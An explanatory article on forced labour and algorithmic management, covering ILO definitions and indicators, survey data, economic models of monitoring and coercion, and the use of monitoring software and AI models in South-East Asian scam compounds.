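# AI and the coercive control of workers

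## What forced labour and algorithmic management are

Forced labour is work that someone does under threat and without free consent. Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, monitoring and rating work, and punishing poor results. Forced labour existed centuries before computers, and most people managed by software have ordinary jobs. The two overlap when an employer, a labour platform, a criminal group or a state uses software to keep people doing work they cannot refuse or leave.

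### The two elements of forced labour

The generally used definition of forced labour comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency. Article 2 of the ILO's *Forced Labour Convention* (1930), or Convention No. 29, defines it as all work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" and for which the person "has not offered himself voluntarily". Almost every ILO member state has ratified the convention. Both conditions must be met, so a worker whom a recruiter misled but who can leave the next morning without fear of a penalty is not in forced labour.

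The menace of a penalty covers more than violence. According to *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook by the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers, a threat is enough even if nobody carries it out, and it may be aimed at a relative or a co-worker. The worker may stand to lose wages, housing or land, or may fear being reported to the immigration authorities. In 2018 an international conference of labour statisticians agreed guidelines for counting forced labour, which also list threats of dismissal or deportation where an employer abuses a worker's vulnerability.

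Voluntary consent means that the worker took the job freely, knew what it was, and remains free to leave at any time. A worker recruited with a false promise has not consented, because they would not have accepted the real job. Consent can also end after the worker takes the job. The ILO's *Hard to see, harder to count* (2024), a manual for survey researchers, counts coercion that occurs when a person takes a job, while they do it, or when they try to quit. Someone who took a job willingly is in forced labour once the employer locks away their passport to stop them going home.

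Dismissal is a difficult case because nearly every employer can dismiss people. A warehouse worker who misses a quota (the output or pace a worker must reach to avoid a penalty) may well lose the job. That worker faces a penalty, but accepted the work and can resign. The position changes if resigning would also mean losing a visa or a home, or being left with a debt they cannot pay. The same quota software can therefore be harsh management in one workplace and a means of forced labour in another, so investigators have to look at the worker's circumstances as well as the rule.

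The definition applies to any type of contract, so people whom platforms treat as independent contractors can also be in forced labour. It covers work imposed by private or public parties, although Convention No. 29 exempts five kinds of compulsory work: military service of a purely military character, normal civic duties, labour after a court conviction (under public supervision, and not for private firms), work in emergencies such as war or flood, and minor communal services. Convention No. 105 of 1957 prohibits labour that a state imposes as political education, punishment for strikes, labour discipline, a means of economic development or a form of discrimination.

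### The eleven indicators

Threats and a lack of consent are hard to observe from outside, so the ILO publishes eleven indicators of forced labour for inspectors, companies and police. The examples here are based on the explanations in the handbook.

| Indicator | Example |
|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | An employer underpays a migrant whose right to stay depends on the job |
| Deception | A recruiter promises one job and delivers the worker to another |
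| Restriction of movement | Guards or surveillance cameras control who leaves the site |
| Isolation | A remote farm takes away its workers' phones |
| Physical and sexual violence | A supervisor beats a worker who tried to escape |
| Intimidation and threats | A manager threatens to report a worker to the immigration authorities |
| Retention of identity documents | An employer keeps the passports of migrant staff |
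| Withholding of wages | A factory holds back months of pay so that nobody quits |
| Debt bondage | A recruiter inflates the interest on a debt that the worker must work off |
| Abusive working and living conditions | Workers handle dangerous materials without protection and sleep in overcrowded rooms |
| Excessive overtime | Workers must do overtime to earn even the minimum wage |

A single indicator is a reason to investigate, not proof of forced labour. ILO and IOE state that excessive overtime and abusive conditions are not enough by themselves to establish it. Several indicators together can be enough if they show both coercion and a lack of consent. No indicator specifically covers automated quotas or penalties, and surveillance cameras appear only as a way of confining people. An investigator who finds software that docks pay or sets an impossible pace therefore has to fit it under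 another heading, such as threats or abuse of vulnerability.

The European Commission's guidelines on the EU ban on products made with forced labour, as summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), repeat most of the ILO's list. For suspected forced labour by a state, they add surveillance as a separate factor, along with others such as detention and the denial of state services.

Some campaigners think such checklists misdirect attention. Freedom Collaborative's *How forced labour indicator checklists can mask the structural drivers of exploitation* describes a case study of India's sugarcane sector by The Remedy Project, which interviewed workers, contractors and farmers in Maharashtra. The study concluded that monitoring with indicators does not prevent exploitation, because causes such as pricing policies and purchasing practices lie outside the workplace. This argument concerns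 prevention and does not count against using the indicators to recognise forced labour.

### Trafficking, slavery and labour exploitation

A United Nations protocol of 2000 defines trafficking in persons by an act, a means and a purpose. The act is to recruit, move, harbour or receive a person. The means is force, fraud, deception, abuse of power or of vulnerability, or payment to someone who controls the person. The purpose is exploitation, which includes forced labour, sexual exploitation, slavery and the removal of organs. Trafficking describes how someone gets a person into exploitation or keeps them there, while forced labour describes the work itself. A gang that lures job-seekers abroad and makes them work under threat commits both. Slavery is narrower, and a convention of 1926 defines it as the exercise of powers of ownership over a person.

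Labour exploitation is the widest of these terms. It means abusive pay, hours or conditions imposed on people with little choice, and it does not always amount to forced labour. A courier who earns less than the legal minimum but is free to quit is exploited but not in forced labour. Governments sometimes change which kinds of exploitation they treat as modern slavery. According to Freedom United's *Scammed migrant worker pushes UK to change modern slavery policy* (November 2026), the British Home Office is to recognise the financial exploitation of migrant workers as modern slavery, after a Pakistani care worker brought a legal challenge.

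### How many people are in forced labour

On any given day in 2021, the year of the latest global estimate, 27.6 million people were in forced labour, or 3.5 in every thousand people worldwide. The figure comes from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, which the human rights group Walk Free produces with the ILO and the International Organization for Migration (IOM). About 17.3 million of them worked in the private economy outside the sex trade, and the other 10.3 million were in forced commercial sexual exploitation or state-imposed work. About 3.3 million of the total were children. More than half of all forced labour was in upper-middle-income or high-income countries, and migrant workers were three times as likely as other workers to be in it.

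The three organisations drew these numbers from very different sources, according to the methodology volume of ILO, Walk Free and IOM's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2025). For adults in the private economy, they ran national surveys in 68 countries through the Gallup World Poll and asked about the previous five years. They had no such surveys for the sex trade or for children, so they built statistical models from the case records of trafficking victims whom aid organisations had helped. For forced labour by states, they began with comments from the ILO's own expert committee, then searched reports by UN agencies, academics, campaign groups and the press.

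The total is therefore most reliable for adults in private work and much less reliable elsewhere. A household survey cannot reach someone locked inside a compound, though the five-year question may pick up people who have got out. Gallup also did not interview in areas too dangerous for its staff. When the estimate came out, a scholar of modern slavery asked in The Conversation's *UN slavery estimate raises question* whether the headline figure of about 50 million, which includes forced marriage, could be right. Forced labour appeared to have grown by 2.7 million since the 2016 estimate, from 3.4 to 3.5 people per thousand, but the 2021 round was the first to follow the 2018 guidelines, so the change in method may explain part of the rise.

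The estimates sort people by sector, age, sex and region. They do not record the tools employers use, so nobody can tell from them how many people in forced labour work under the control of software.

### What algorithmic management does

Researchers of computer-supported work define algorithmic management as "the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms", a definition that *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, takes from earlier literature. The term was first applied to ride-hailing and delivery apps and now also covers offices, warehouses and banks. It includes software that assists managers without replacing them, such as a program that ranks staff so that a supervisor can decide whom to discipline.

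The functions of algorithmic management are easiest to see on online labour platforms, where workers sell services such as programming, teaching or small data tasks over the internet. *Algorithmic control* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, describes these functions. Task allocation decides who gets which job, when, and with what time limit; a platform may match people to projects by skills, availability or past bids. Monitoring records what workers do, through logged hours, screenshots, keystrokes and messages. Evaluation uses these records to judge workers, usually with a score that combines client ratings with completion rates and response times. Discipline attaches consequences to the score. A platform can withhold better-paid work, send a warning, or end a worker's access to work by blocking the account, which is known as deactivation.

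These functions feed into each other and often involve pay. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, mentions that orders slow down as a worker nears the threshold for a bonus. Workers believe this is deliberate, though their belief does not prove how the code works. Low transparency is one of the features scholars use to identify algorithmic management in gig work, so workers have little means of checking.

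### AI and fixed rules

Only some of this software is AI. Eurofound's literature review *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* covers both systems that learn from data and simpler ones that follow rules, on the grounds that both significantly affect working conditions. In a rule-based system, a person writes the instructions in advance, for example to suspend any account whose rating drops below a set number. A learning system finds patterns in past records and uses them to predict or classify, and its designers may be unable to say exactly why it scored one worker below another.

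Either kind can perform any of the four functions, though some pairings are more natural. Time clocks and keystroke counters only record. AI is involved when software interprets the recording, for example by judging a caller's mood or spotting a phone in a worker's hand. Allocation may use a simple queue, or it may use prediction, as on the Indian platforms, which combine live and historical data to decide how many workers to deploy and where. Average ratings are arithmetic, whereas a forecast of who will underperform comes from a model. The rule for automatic suspension is often just a threshold, even where a learned model produces the score.

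Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a recent addition to algorithmic management. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, notes that the practice predates them, but because these models can write, they can also give workers instructions and feedback. The evidence on how workers respond is mixed. In a field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, people performed about as well under an AI manager as under a human one and found it about as fair. In five other studies, some with a manager built on the early model GPT-3, participants reported lower status and more negative emotions. All of these people could leave whenever they liked, so we can learn little from these experiments about workers who cannot.

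### How common it is

The best figures on algorithmic management come from Europe. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the agency's 2024 European Working Conditions Survey and covers only employees. In the EU, 19% said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks, and 10% that one sets their working hours. Algorithmic management was most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport.

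The European Commission's research centre ran a separate telephone survey, AIM-WORK, of 70,316 people in all 27 member states in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37% of workers had their working hours digitally monitored and 36% had their entry and exit monitored. Software automatically allocated working time for 24%. Only about 2% worked under every form of monitoring and algorithmic management at once, and they reported clearly worse conditions, with more stress and less autonomy.

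The 24% and Eurofound's 10% are not directly comparable, because the surveys worded the question differently and Eurofound's figure covers only employees. Eurofound also treats performance monitoring as part of algorithmic management, while AIM-WORK counts it separately. Eurofound asked about "computer programs", so its percentages include both software that follows fixed rules and AI. AIM-WORK found that 30% of workers had used AI tools for work in the past year, but they were mostly using chatbots to write or translate, which is different from being managed by an AI system.

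Online platforms use software to monitor and control workers much more extensively. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed almost 4,000 online platform workers in 15 EU member states. Some 78% reported time tracking, 67% monitoring of their communications, and 53% screen monitoring through screenshots or keystroke logs. More than 40% worked under a system of warnings for substandard work, and between 20% and 27% under one that could immediately suspend or close their accounts. Eurofound placed 43% in a group it calls "comprehensive control", which combines heavy surveillance, rankings, little choice of tasks and sanctions. Software developers and people providing AI services were among the most tightly controlled. The survey did not cover couriers or drivers.

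According to Eurofound, employees under algorithmic management also report higher demands and more strain, and performance monitoring has the strongest link with poor health and well-being. A single survey cannot show whether the software or the strain came first, since firms may install such software in jobs that were already hard. The figures also do not measure coercion. Most of the employees surveyed can resign, so the results do not show how monitoring changes the position of workers who cannot.

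### Developers, vendors and deployers

Responsibility for this software can be spread across three roles. The AI developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, builds the underlying model. The software vendor builds and sells a monitoring or management product, sometimes based on a developer's model. In that case, the vendor's software sends requests to the model through a connection called an API. The deployer is the employer, platform, state body or criminal group that uses the product on workers.

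Suppose a call centre buys a program that scores its agents' conversations. The call centre, as deployer, sets the quota and decides who loses pay. The vendor designed the score and knows who bought it. The developer receives requests to summarise or grade conversations and may not know that anyone's wages depend on the answers. Each has different knowledge and a different power to intervene, so the law may impose different duties on them.

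One company can hold more than one of these roles. A delivery platform that writes its own dispatch software is both vendor and deployer. A clocking-in system with fixed rules has no AI developer. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a vendor or a criminal group can run it on its own machines, and the developer cannot check the requests because it never receives them.

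## How cheaper monitoring can strengthen coercion

Anyone who makes people work under threat has to notice when they slow down, hide or run away. For most of history, this required overseers, whose cost limited how many workers one employer could control. Employers can now do part of this monitoring with sensors, activity logs and software, at a much lower cost per worker. Economists studied supervision costs long before AI reached the workplace, mainly to explain unemployment and slavery. Applying their models to today's software is an inference, and most evidence on that software comes from workers who are free to quit.

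### A simple inequality

Suppose an employer demands an amount of effort that costs the worker e, counting tiredness, pain and lost time. If the worker does less, there is a probability q that the employer finds out and imposes a penalty P. A worker who weighs only the average outcome complies when

q × P ≥ e

Suppose the effort an employer demands is a burden of 1 to the worker. If a supervisor notices one lapse in twenty (q = 0.05), the penalty must be at least 20, in the same units, for the worker to comply. If software raises q tenfold, to 0.5, the employer can cut the penalty to 2 and the worker will still comply, or keep the penalty at 20 and demand effort with a burden of 10. The employer can also choose something in between, such as a penalty of 10 for effort with a burden of 5.

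These numbers are illustrative. A supervisor who already notices half of all lapses can at most double the pressure by monitoring perfectly, because q cannot exceed 1. Cheap monitoring should therefore make the most difference to workers who used to be hard to watch because they were scattered, mobile or working at screens.

The inequality also assumes that the employer never punishes a worker who complied. If the software wrongly flags compliant workers with probability f, complying only lowers the risk of a penalty from q to f, and the condition becomes (q − f) × P ≥ e. Software that makes more of these errors can therefore lead to harsher threats. With q at 0.5 and f at 0.3, the employer needs a penalty of 5 instead of 2 to get the same effort, and three in ten compliant workers suffer it.

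The same arithmetic applies to escape. Suppose freedom is worth 5 to a captive worker and the penalty for a failed attempt is 20. If guards catch one runaway in ten, an attempt brings an average gain of 4.5 against an average penalty of 2, so it is worth trying. If cameras and phone tracking raise the odds of capture to one in two, the average gain falls to 2.5 and the average penalty rises to 10, so the worker stays. The threat can keep the worker there without physical violence, and the ILO's definition of forced labour covers involuntary work done under such a threat.

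### When the only penalty is dismissal

The economists Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, modelled ordinary employees whose employer can do nothing worse than fire them. If jobs were plentiful and all paid the same, a fired worker would walk straight into another one. Dismissal would cost nothing, and everyone would shirk. Firms therefore pay more than the worker could expect without the job, so that the job is worth keeping. The lowest wage that prevents shirking is given by

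w ≥ rV + (r + b + q)e/q

Here w is the wage and e is again the cost of effort. The symbol q now stands for the rate per unit of time at which the employer catches shirkers, so it can exceed 1. People also lose or leave their jobs for unrelated reasons, such as moving house, at the rate b. Workers discount the future at the rate r. V is the expected lifetime value of being unemployed, so rV is the outside option expressed as income per period.

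The condition comes from comparing an honest worker, who receives w − e each period and loses the job at rate b, with a shirker, who receives the full w but loses the job at the faster rate b + q. A worker has no reason to shirk when the lifetime value of honest work is at least as high as that of shirking, and rearranging that comparison gives the formula. It also gives q × (J − V) ≥ e, where J is the lifetime value of having the job, which is the simple inequality with job loss as the penalty.

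With e = 1 and r + b = 0.1, the formula yields these values:

| Detection rate q | Required wage above the outside option | Loss from dismissal (J − V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.1 |

The required wage includes 1 to compensate the worker for effort. The rest is the premium that makes the job worth keeping, and it falls from 1 to 0.1 as q rises from 0.1 to 1. The employer gets the same work for less money, and the worker's job ends up hardly better than unemployment.

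These figures hold the outside option fixed. When every firm monitors better, wages fall, but firms hire more people, so unemployment also falls and some workers gain. Shapiro and Stiglitz found that firms can still monitor too much. Where output grows in proportion to labour, firms spend more on monitoring than is good for the economy as a whole, and a tax on it would help. In *Harms of AI* (2021), the economist Daron Acemoglu applied this reasoning to AI. Part of a firm's gain from closer monitoring is money its workers lose, so a firm may pay for surveillance that adds little to output.

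Shapiro and Stiglitz also asked why employers do not take a deposit that workers forfeit if they shirk. At a detection rate of 0.1, a forfeit of 10 removes the need for any premium, and at a rate of 1, a forfeit of 1 is enough. But many workers have no money to put down, and the employer would be tempted to accuse honest workers and keep their deposits. Outsiders cannot easily observe effort, so they could not tell who was lying.

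Free workers can refuse a job that requires a deposit they would lose for poor work, but people in forced labour often have such terms imposed on them. Withheld wages work like a deposit the worker never agreed to, and so does a debt to a recruiter if the employer can add to it for each missed quota. Monitoring software makes these arrangements easier to run. It may also make a false accusation more convincing, since a score on a dashboard looks more objective than a foreman's word. Some workers also lose far more than their wages if they are dismissed. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that large losses from dismissal, such as the expense of moving, can make people work hard even at full employment. The threat of losing a visa or housing tied to the job has the same effect.

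### Supervision under slavery

Slaveholders could use pain instead of a wage premium, yet slavery became much more common in some kinds of work than in others. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, explained this by distinguishing effort-intensive work, such as hauling, where output depends mostly on how hard people work, from care-intensive work, where it depends on attention. An overseer can see who is working hard, and fear makes people work harder, but it also makes them worse at work that needs a clear head. According to one of the works on anxiety that Fenoaltea cites, no more than 20 to 25% of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles.

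In the silver mines of late colonial Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pickmen at the seam were all free. In the gold workings of the Colombian Chocó, where miners washed gold out of loose deposits, slaves gained their freedom unusually often, which Fenoaltea attributes to the care the task required. Costly equipment and plants such as vines had a similar effect, because a careless or resentful worker could ruin them. By Fenoaltea's estimates, a slave in a Roman vineyard tended vines and other improvements worth about five times the slave's price. In the American South, the property at risk from careless work was worth about a quarter of the price of an average slave.

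Owners could also reorganise work to make it easier to supervise. The National Humanities Center, an American research institute, describes how planters adopted gang labour, which divided cultivation into simple tasks. Field hands worked in step while an overseer or driver with a whip watched them closely.

Software that counts parcels, keystrokes or messages can do something similar by turning a job into small units that a manager can check. On Fenoaltea's account, this should make coercion cheaper mainly in work that people can do while frightened. AI that grades conversations or judges the quality of an answer may do less to extend coercion into care-intensive work. A manager could use it to spot a careless answer, but if fear was the reason for the carelessness, a further threat would not improve the next answer. Scam compounds are one obvious exception to this pattern, since managers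 there use fines and violence on people whose job is to write persuasive messages.

### Threats that make leaving worse

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) centres on how an employer stops people from walking out, which neither the wage model nor the slavery model explains. In its model, an employer decides how much to spend on "guns", meaning guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favour the employer and other means of coercion, and at the same time offers the worker a contract. A worker who refuses it receives u − g, where u is the outside option and g is the harm the employer can do to someone who leaves. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level a, which is the probability that the work succeeds. The employer pays a wage for success and can punish failure.

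To keep the worker, the employer only has to offer a deal as good as u − g, the value of the worker's alternatives minus the threat. Each extra unit of threat therefore cuts the wage for success by one unit. This saves the employer half a unit on average if the worker succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if the worker succeeds nine times in ten. Threats are worth more to employers who want high effort, so in this model coercion and effort rise together. When coercion becomes cheaper, workers try harder and are worse off. If it becomes cheap enough, they work so hard that the extra output is no longer worth the strain.

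In the model, workers with nowhere else to go face more coercion, even though an employer might seem to have little need to threaten them. They accept worse terms, so the employer can draw more effort from them. More effort leads to success more often, so the employer has more wages to pay and gains more by using threats to cut them. Improving a worker's alternatives helps the worker both directly, by raising u, and indirectly, by reducing coercion, g.

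Coercion by one employer also weakens workers elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky let γ be the chance that someone who escapes ends up with another coercive employer. Each unit of average coercion then lowers everyone's outside option by γ/(1 − γ), which is one unit at γ = 0.5 and four at γ = 0.8. A blacklist of "troublemakers" shared among lawful employers would plausibly raise γ, because people who had run away could then find work only in the worst places.

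The model has no separate term for monitoring technology, but software could enter it in two ways. Location tracking, face recognition at gates and searches of workers' phones make it cheaper to stop or punish those who leave, which amounts to a lower price for guns. Monitoring output makes it easier to tie pay and punishment to effort. The same phone app can do both by recording a worker's pace and whereabouts. For forced labour, control over leaving is more serious, because without it a worker facing an impossible quota can quit.

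Coerced workers can earn about as much money as free ones and still be worse off, so decent pay does not prove consent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also point out that in standard models of this kind, employers with perfect monitoring would never have to punish anyone, because every worker would know that a lapse meant certain punishment and would comply. An inspector who finds no injuries at a closely monitored site has therefore learned little about whether the people there are free to leave.

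Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer a different explanation from Fenoaltea's for why coercion is rarer in skilled work. In their model, the more productive a worker becomes for a coercive employer, the more coercion that employer uses. Workers therefore have good reason not to learn skills useful only in that job. Better monitoring would not remove this problem unless the employer could also monitor learning.

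### When monitoring helps workers

Monitoring can also make coercion less brutal. A tenfold rise in q allows the penalty to fall tenfold, so an employer who used to beat workers could get the same work by docking small sums. Whether employers do this depends on how much punishing workers also hurts the employer. An injured worker produces nothing for a while, and violence may attract the police, so an employer who faces these consequences has a reason to monitor more and punish less. An employer who can punish without consequences has little reason to hold back, and may use better monitoring entirely to extract more effort. The worker remains under threat in either case, though a fine does less harm than a beating.

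Records can also protect workers. A digital time clock that workers can consult shows how many hours went unpaid, and location data can confirm that someone never left a site for months. Shapiro and Stiglitz's objection to deposits was that outsiders cannot check who shirked. A trustworthy record would let a court or an inspector check, which would make false accusations riskier for the employer. For this to work, someone outside the firm must be able to see the record and the employer must not be able to edit it, but most monitoring products give the employer control of the account.

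The models suggest that monitoring strengthens coercion when workers cannot leave, when the employer can impose heavy penalties, and when nobody outside can check the employer's claims. They do not show that monitoring always harms workers. Where workers can quit and the law limits penalties, closer monitoring may still make jobs more stressful and less well paid, but that is not forced labour.

### Workplaces in four countries

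If the setting matters this much, similar software should have different effects in different countries. The ILO and the European Commission looked for such differences in Italy, France, India and South Africa. *Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024) reports case studies from logistics and healthcare. The tools included hand-held scanners, robots that pick and store goods, software that plans postal routes, hospital dashboards and WhatsApp groups. Some used machine learning, but many did not.

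In logistics, the clearest harm was in South Africa, where workers faced a heavier workload, constant monitoring and some punishment. They had also learned to use the new equipment without getting better pay or recognition for it. South African unions told the researchers that the real problem was the way managers treated staff, not the technology. Monitoring was already routine in Indian logistics too. In Italy and France, the researchers thought legal safeguards were preventing a major impact for now, and workers at one Italian company said the tools had reduced physical strain and stress.

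The healthcare cases varied more. In South Africa, continuous monitoring and evaluation directly affected staff's pay and access to work. In India, digital systems let hospital managers see more of what doctors and nurses did, but had not so far affected job quality. In the Italian and French hospitals, the tools cut time spent on non-medical tasks and relieved some of the pressure, although most were still voluntary pilots.

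An ILO report of April 2025 described these results more bluntly than the underlying study did. According to Rajora (2025), in *Algorithmic management of work led to decline in job quality*, the report stated that the technologies had reduced job quality in both South Africa and India but had no significant negative effect in France and Italy. It concluded that "it is the implementation, not the technology itself, that influences outcomes". The underlying study found the effect on job quality much more evident in South Africa than in India, and called the findings for Italian and French logistics inconclusive.

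The study's design explains the hesitation. The researchers planned to study sixteen workplaces, two for each sector in each country, but many employers refused, leaving five in Europe and six in India and South Africa. The researchers expect that some of the participating firms wanted to advertise good practice. Employers agreed the list of interviewees in advance, and managers sat in on some interviews, particularly at one Italian logistics company. Union representatives were hard to reach, and some workers declined to talk. Since the tools also varied a good deal, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a country's laws from the effects of the tool, the pilot stage or a manager's presence at the interview.

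In a much larger study, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the AIM-WORK survey to compare the 27 EU member states. They found that algorithmic management goes with less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress. The link was strongest where software directed how workers did a task and how fast, and it grew when workers faced several practices at once. Its strength also varied substantially between countries. Neither AIM-WORK nor Eurofound's survey can show what caused the stress, but AIM-WORK does not depend on employers to choose who answers.

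Neither study set out to examine forced labour or tested what happens to people who cannot quit, but both support the general idea that law and workplace relations change the effects of monitoring. Rani and colleagues cite an older case that is closer to the mechanism. Researchers in Britain described a delivery app that paid workers automatically once they finished all their deliveries and withheld payment from those who logged off early. That rule works like Shapiro and Stiglitz's deposit, and the app applied it without a supervisor.

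### A British warning about profiling

Software can also help an employer find the workers who are easiest to coerce. The Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority, a British agency that licenses labour suppliers and investigates exploitation, raised this fear in a January 2026 briefing. *Emerging Technology and Labour Exploitation* (Pandya and Storm, 2026) suggests that employers could use AI to sort workers by how likely they are to report abuse. The software might draw on lateness, personnel records and internal messages. Employers could then give worse shifts to people who query a payslip. They might also single out migrants who are in debt, need housing or speak little English, and offer them inducements to stay in bad conditions.

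In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion is most profitable with workers who have poor alternatives, and the model assumes that employers know who these workers are. A profiling tool could help real employers identify them. It would also reduce the risk of exposure, since an employer could reserve the worst treatment for people who would not complain. This danger is separate from that of better effort monitoring (a higher q), because the employer learns about a worker's vulnerability instead of their effort.

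The evidence that cheaper monitoring strengthens coercion is thin. On profiling workers by how likely they are to report abuse, Pandya and Storm rely on warnings from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, and the Trades Union Congress, Britain's union federation. They name no employer that has done this and describe no victim.

Other parts of the briefing are better supported. Workers in Britain have described unpredictable hours and penalties for missed shifts under automatic scheduling. Warehouse, delivery and logistics workers have reported software that tracks their walking speed, scanning rate and idle time, and many said they felt pressured to work at unsafe speeds or skip rest breaks to avoid penalties. These accounts are evidence of pressure at work, but they do not show that anyone was in forced labour or that all the software was AI.

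Pandya and Storm acknowledge some of the gaps in their evidence. No British case studies yet show AI being used to falsify attendance or payroll records. They also found no public case of AI in the recruitment scams that have trapped migrant care workers, although the government has revoked nearly 2,000 sponsorship licences for rule-breaking. Elsewhere they apply findings from other fields to labour exploitation. For instance, they extend findings on sexual blackmail with fabricated images to the silencing of workers. They drafted parts of the text with Copilot, an AI assistant, and state that they reviewed all of it. The briefing gives inspectors a useful list of things to look for. To test the profiling fear, an inspector would need to see which data an employer's software collects and how it allocates shifts.

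## Scam compounds in South-East Asia

A scam compound is a guarded site where a criminal group houses people and makes them defraud strangers online. Many of the workers are trafficking victims, and their managers use chatbots and monitoring products that ordinary offices could buy. Few other workplaces have both such strong evidence of forced labour and direct evidence of AI use. It is harder to establish how much AI adds to the coercion, because the operators also control people with walls, armed guards and electric batons.

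### Who is inside

*A Wicked Problem*, published by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) in February 2026, describes the labour system in detail. Between July and September 2025, OHCHR staff remotely interviewed 19 survivors from ten countries whom traffickers had taken to compounds in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. The office also used written statements from 15 more survivors, published testimony from another 30, and interviews with police, academics and aid groups. This is good evidence of how compounds treat people, but the sample is too small, and too dependent on who got out, to show how common each practice is.

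The same report gives the scam workforce as at least 300,000 people from 66 countries. OHCHR did not count them itself but cites other bodies, including the police organisation Interpol and the United States Institute of Peace, a research institute. Some news reports, such as OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026), treat the figure as the UN's own. The estimate covers the whole workforce, including some people who joined willingly, so it is not a count of people in forced labour.

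Official records do not show how many people in the compounds are victims of trafficking. Between September 2022 and December 2024 the authorities removed 6,364 people from a special economic zone in Laos known for scam operations, but formally recognised only 25 of them as victims. OHCHR attributes such gaps to poor screening.

### Recruitment, debt and confinement

Recruiters offer ordinary jobs in sales, translation, programming, restaurants or driving. Fourteen of the 19 survivors heard about the job from someone they trusted, and in half of those cases that person was also the recruiter. Others answered advertisements on social media. They went through several rounds of interviews, took typing tests and were asked for documents, which made the employer look genuine. Fifteen of the 19 had never heard of scam compounds.

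Citing the UN's drugs and crime office, OHCHR reports that criminals use AI models to find recruits by searching social media for people who show signs of money trouble or distress over work. This is close to the profiling that Pandya and Storm feared in Britain, except that the software finds vulnerable people before they are hired. OHCHR describes nobody who was recruited this way, and most survivors in its own research were recruited through friends, relatives and colleagues. Translation software probably matters more, since it lets operators hire people who share no language with their managers or their targets.

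Debt often begins before the journey. One family mortgaged its farm and pond and took out a bank loan to pay a recruiter $3,000. The operators first produced a written contract when workers arrived. One Bangladeshi man had to sign on for 18 months, promise to earn the company $200,000 and agree to heavy punishments. Some people had to repay their recruitment and living costs before they could leave. One paid more than $3,000, and the operators demanded a $30,000 ransom for another.

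Survivors described the compounds as prisons with locked gates. Operators took passports from most victims and phones from many. Managers warned that the police or immigration officers would punish anyone who got out, and some survivors had seen police officers accept money on the site. Some people died in falls from roofs and balconies while trying to escape.

Some workers knew they would be committing fraud, but most of them did not expect confinement or violence. Operators refused to let people leave even after they had completed their contracts. Workers who cannot leave are in forced labour, whatever they knew when they arrived. OHCHR regards people whom operators deceived, coerced or threatened into scamming as victims of trafficking, and their consent makes no legal difference.

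### Targets and punishments

Working days lasted more than 16 hours and sometimes 19, and some people went months without a day off. A Thai survivor had a target of $9,500 a day and faced a fine, a beating or sale to a harsher compound for missing it. That rate would meet the Bangladeshi man's 18-month target in about three weeks, which suggests that operators set targets at whatever they think they can extract.

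Managers often punished workers in public. At morning assemblies, they tortured members of low-performing teams. A Sri Lankan survivor said that people who missed monthly targets spent hours immersed in water containers. Managers also withheld food, threatened women with forced prostitution and made workers beat each other. Some rules had nothing to do with output, such as bans on yawning, singing or crossing one's legs.

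Compounds fined people who missed targets, which put them in debt. Most of the survivors received some wages, but none got the full salary recruiters had promised, and the deductions grew over time. OHCHR cites a 2022 study of compounds that charged people for breathing the air and for wearing out the keyboard and the floor.

The threat is worse because operators buy and sell workers between compounds, sometimes through online marketplaces. Amnesty International interviewed 58 survivors, and 32 said that operators had sold them, sold others or threatened to.

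A packer who works fast enough will meet a quota of parcels, but a scammer whose target is set in money depends on strangers paying, and can work for 16 hours and still fail. Punishment therefore often falls on people who did the work their managers demanded. In the inequality from the previous section, this is a high rate of false accusation, f, which requires harsher threats. The brutality of the compounds is consistent with that, although operators may have other reasons for it, such as deterring escape.

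### The monitoring products

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, examined the software with help from an Associated Press reporter. For *Deceptive by Design*, published in February 2026, it interviewed scammers in compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines about their tools. It then studied a software suite called 007TG and a translation program called KT Smart Translation through their websites, recruitment notices and, where possible, code.

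CloudSeven, one of the 13 products in the 007TG suite, is office-monitoring software. It lets an employer watch staff desktops remotely, takes screenshots at random moments and records working hours. It also records commuting time, which suggests that it was designed for ordinary firms as well, since workers held in a compound sleep on site. None of these functions needs AI, but the vendor also advertised AI-generated reports on employees' behaviour, based on the collected data, including the screenshots. Such a report could save an overseer from looking through thousands of images to find out who was idle.

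C4ADS downloaded CloudSeven and unpacked the code for its user interface. It found connections to more than 20 AI models and model providers from the United States, France and China, including OpenAI, Claude, Gemini, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The code can send requests to each one through its API and convert the answers into a format that CloudSeven can display. Customers can choose a model to suit the task and switch to another if a provider cuts off access.

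However, a separate program file does the monitoring, and C4ADS could not determine which models, if any, that file uses. The code shows that CloudSeven's customers could reach many models from inside the product, but not that any of these models ever assessed a worker. The evidence for the AI-written reports is the vendor's own advertising. C4ADS also does not describe a specific compound where managers used CloudSeven on trafficked workers. It selected CloudSeven and a second product, SCRM Champion, from the suite because more data about them was available.

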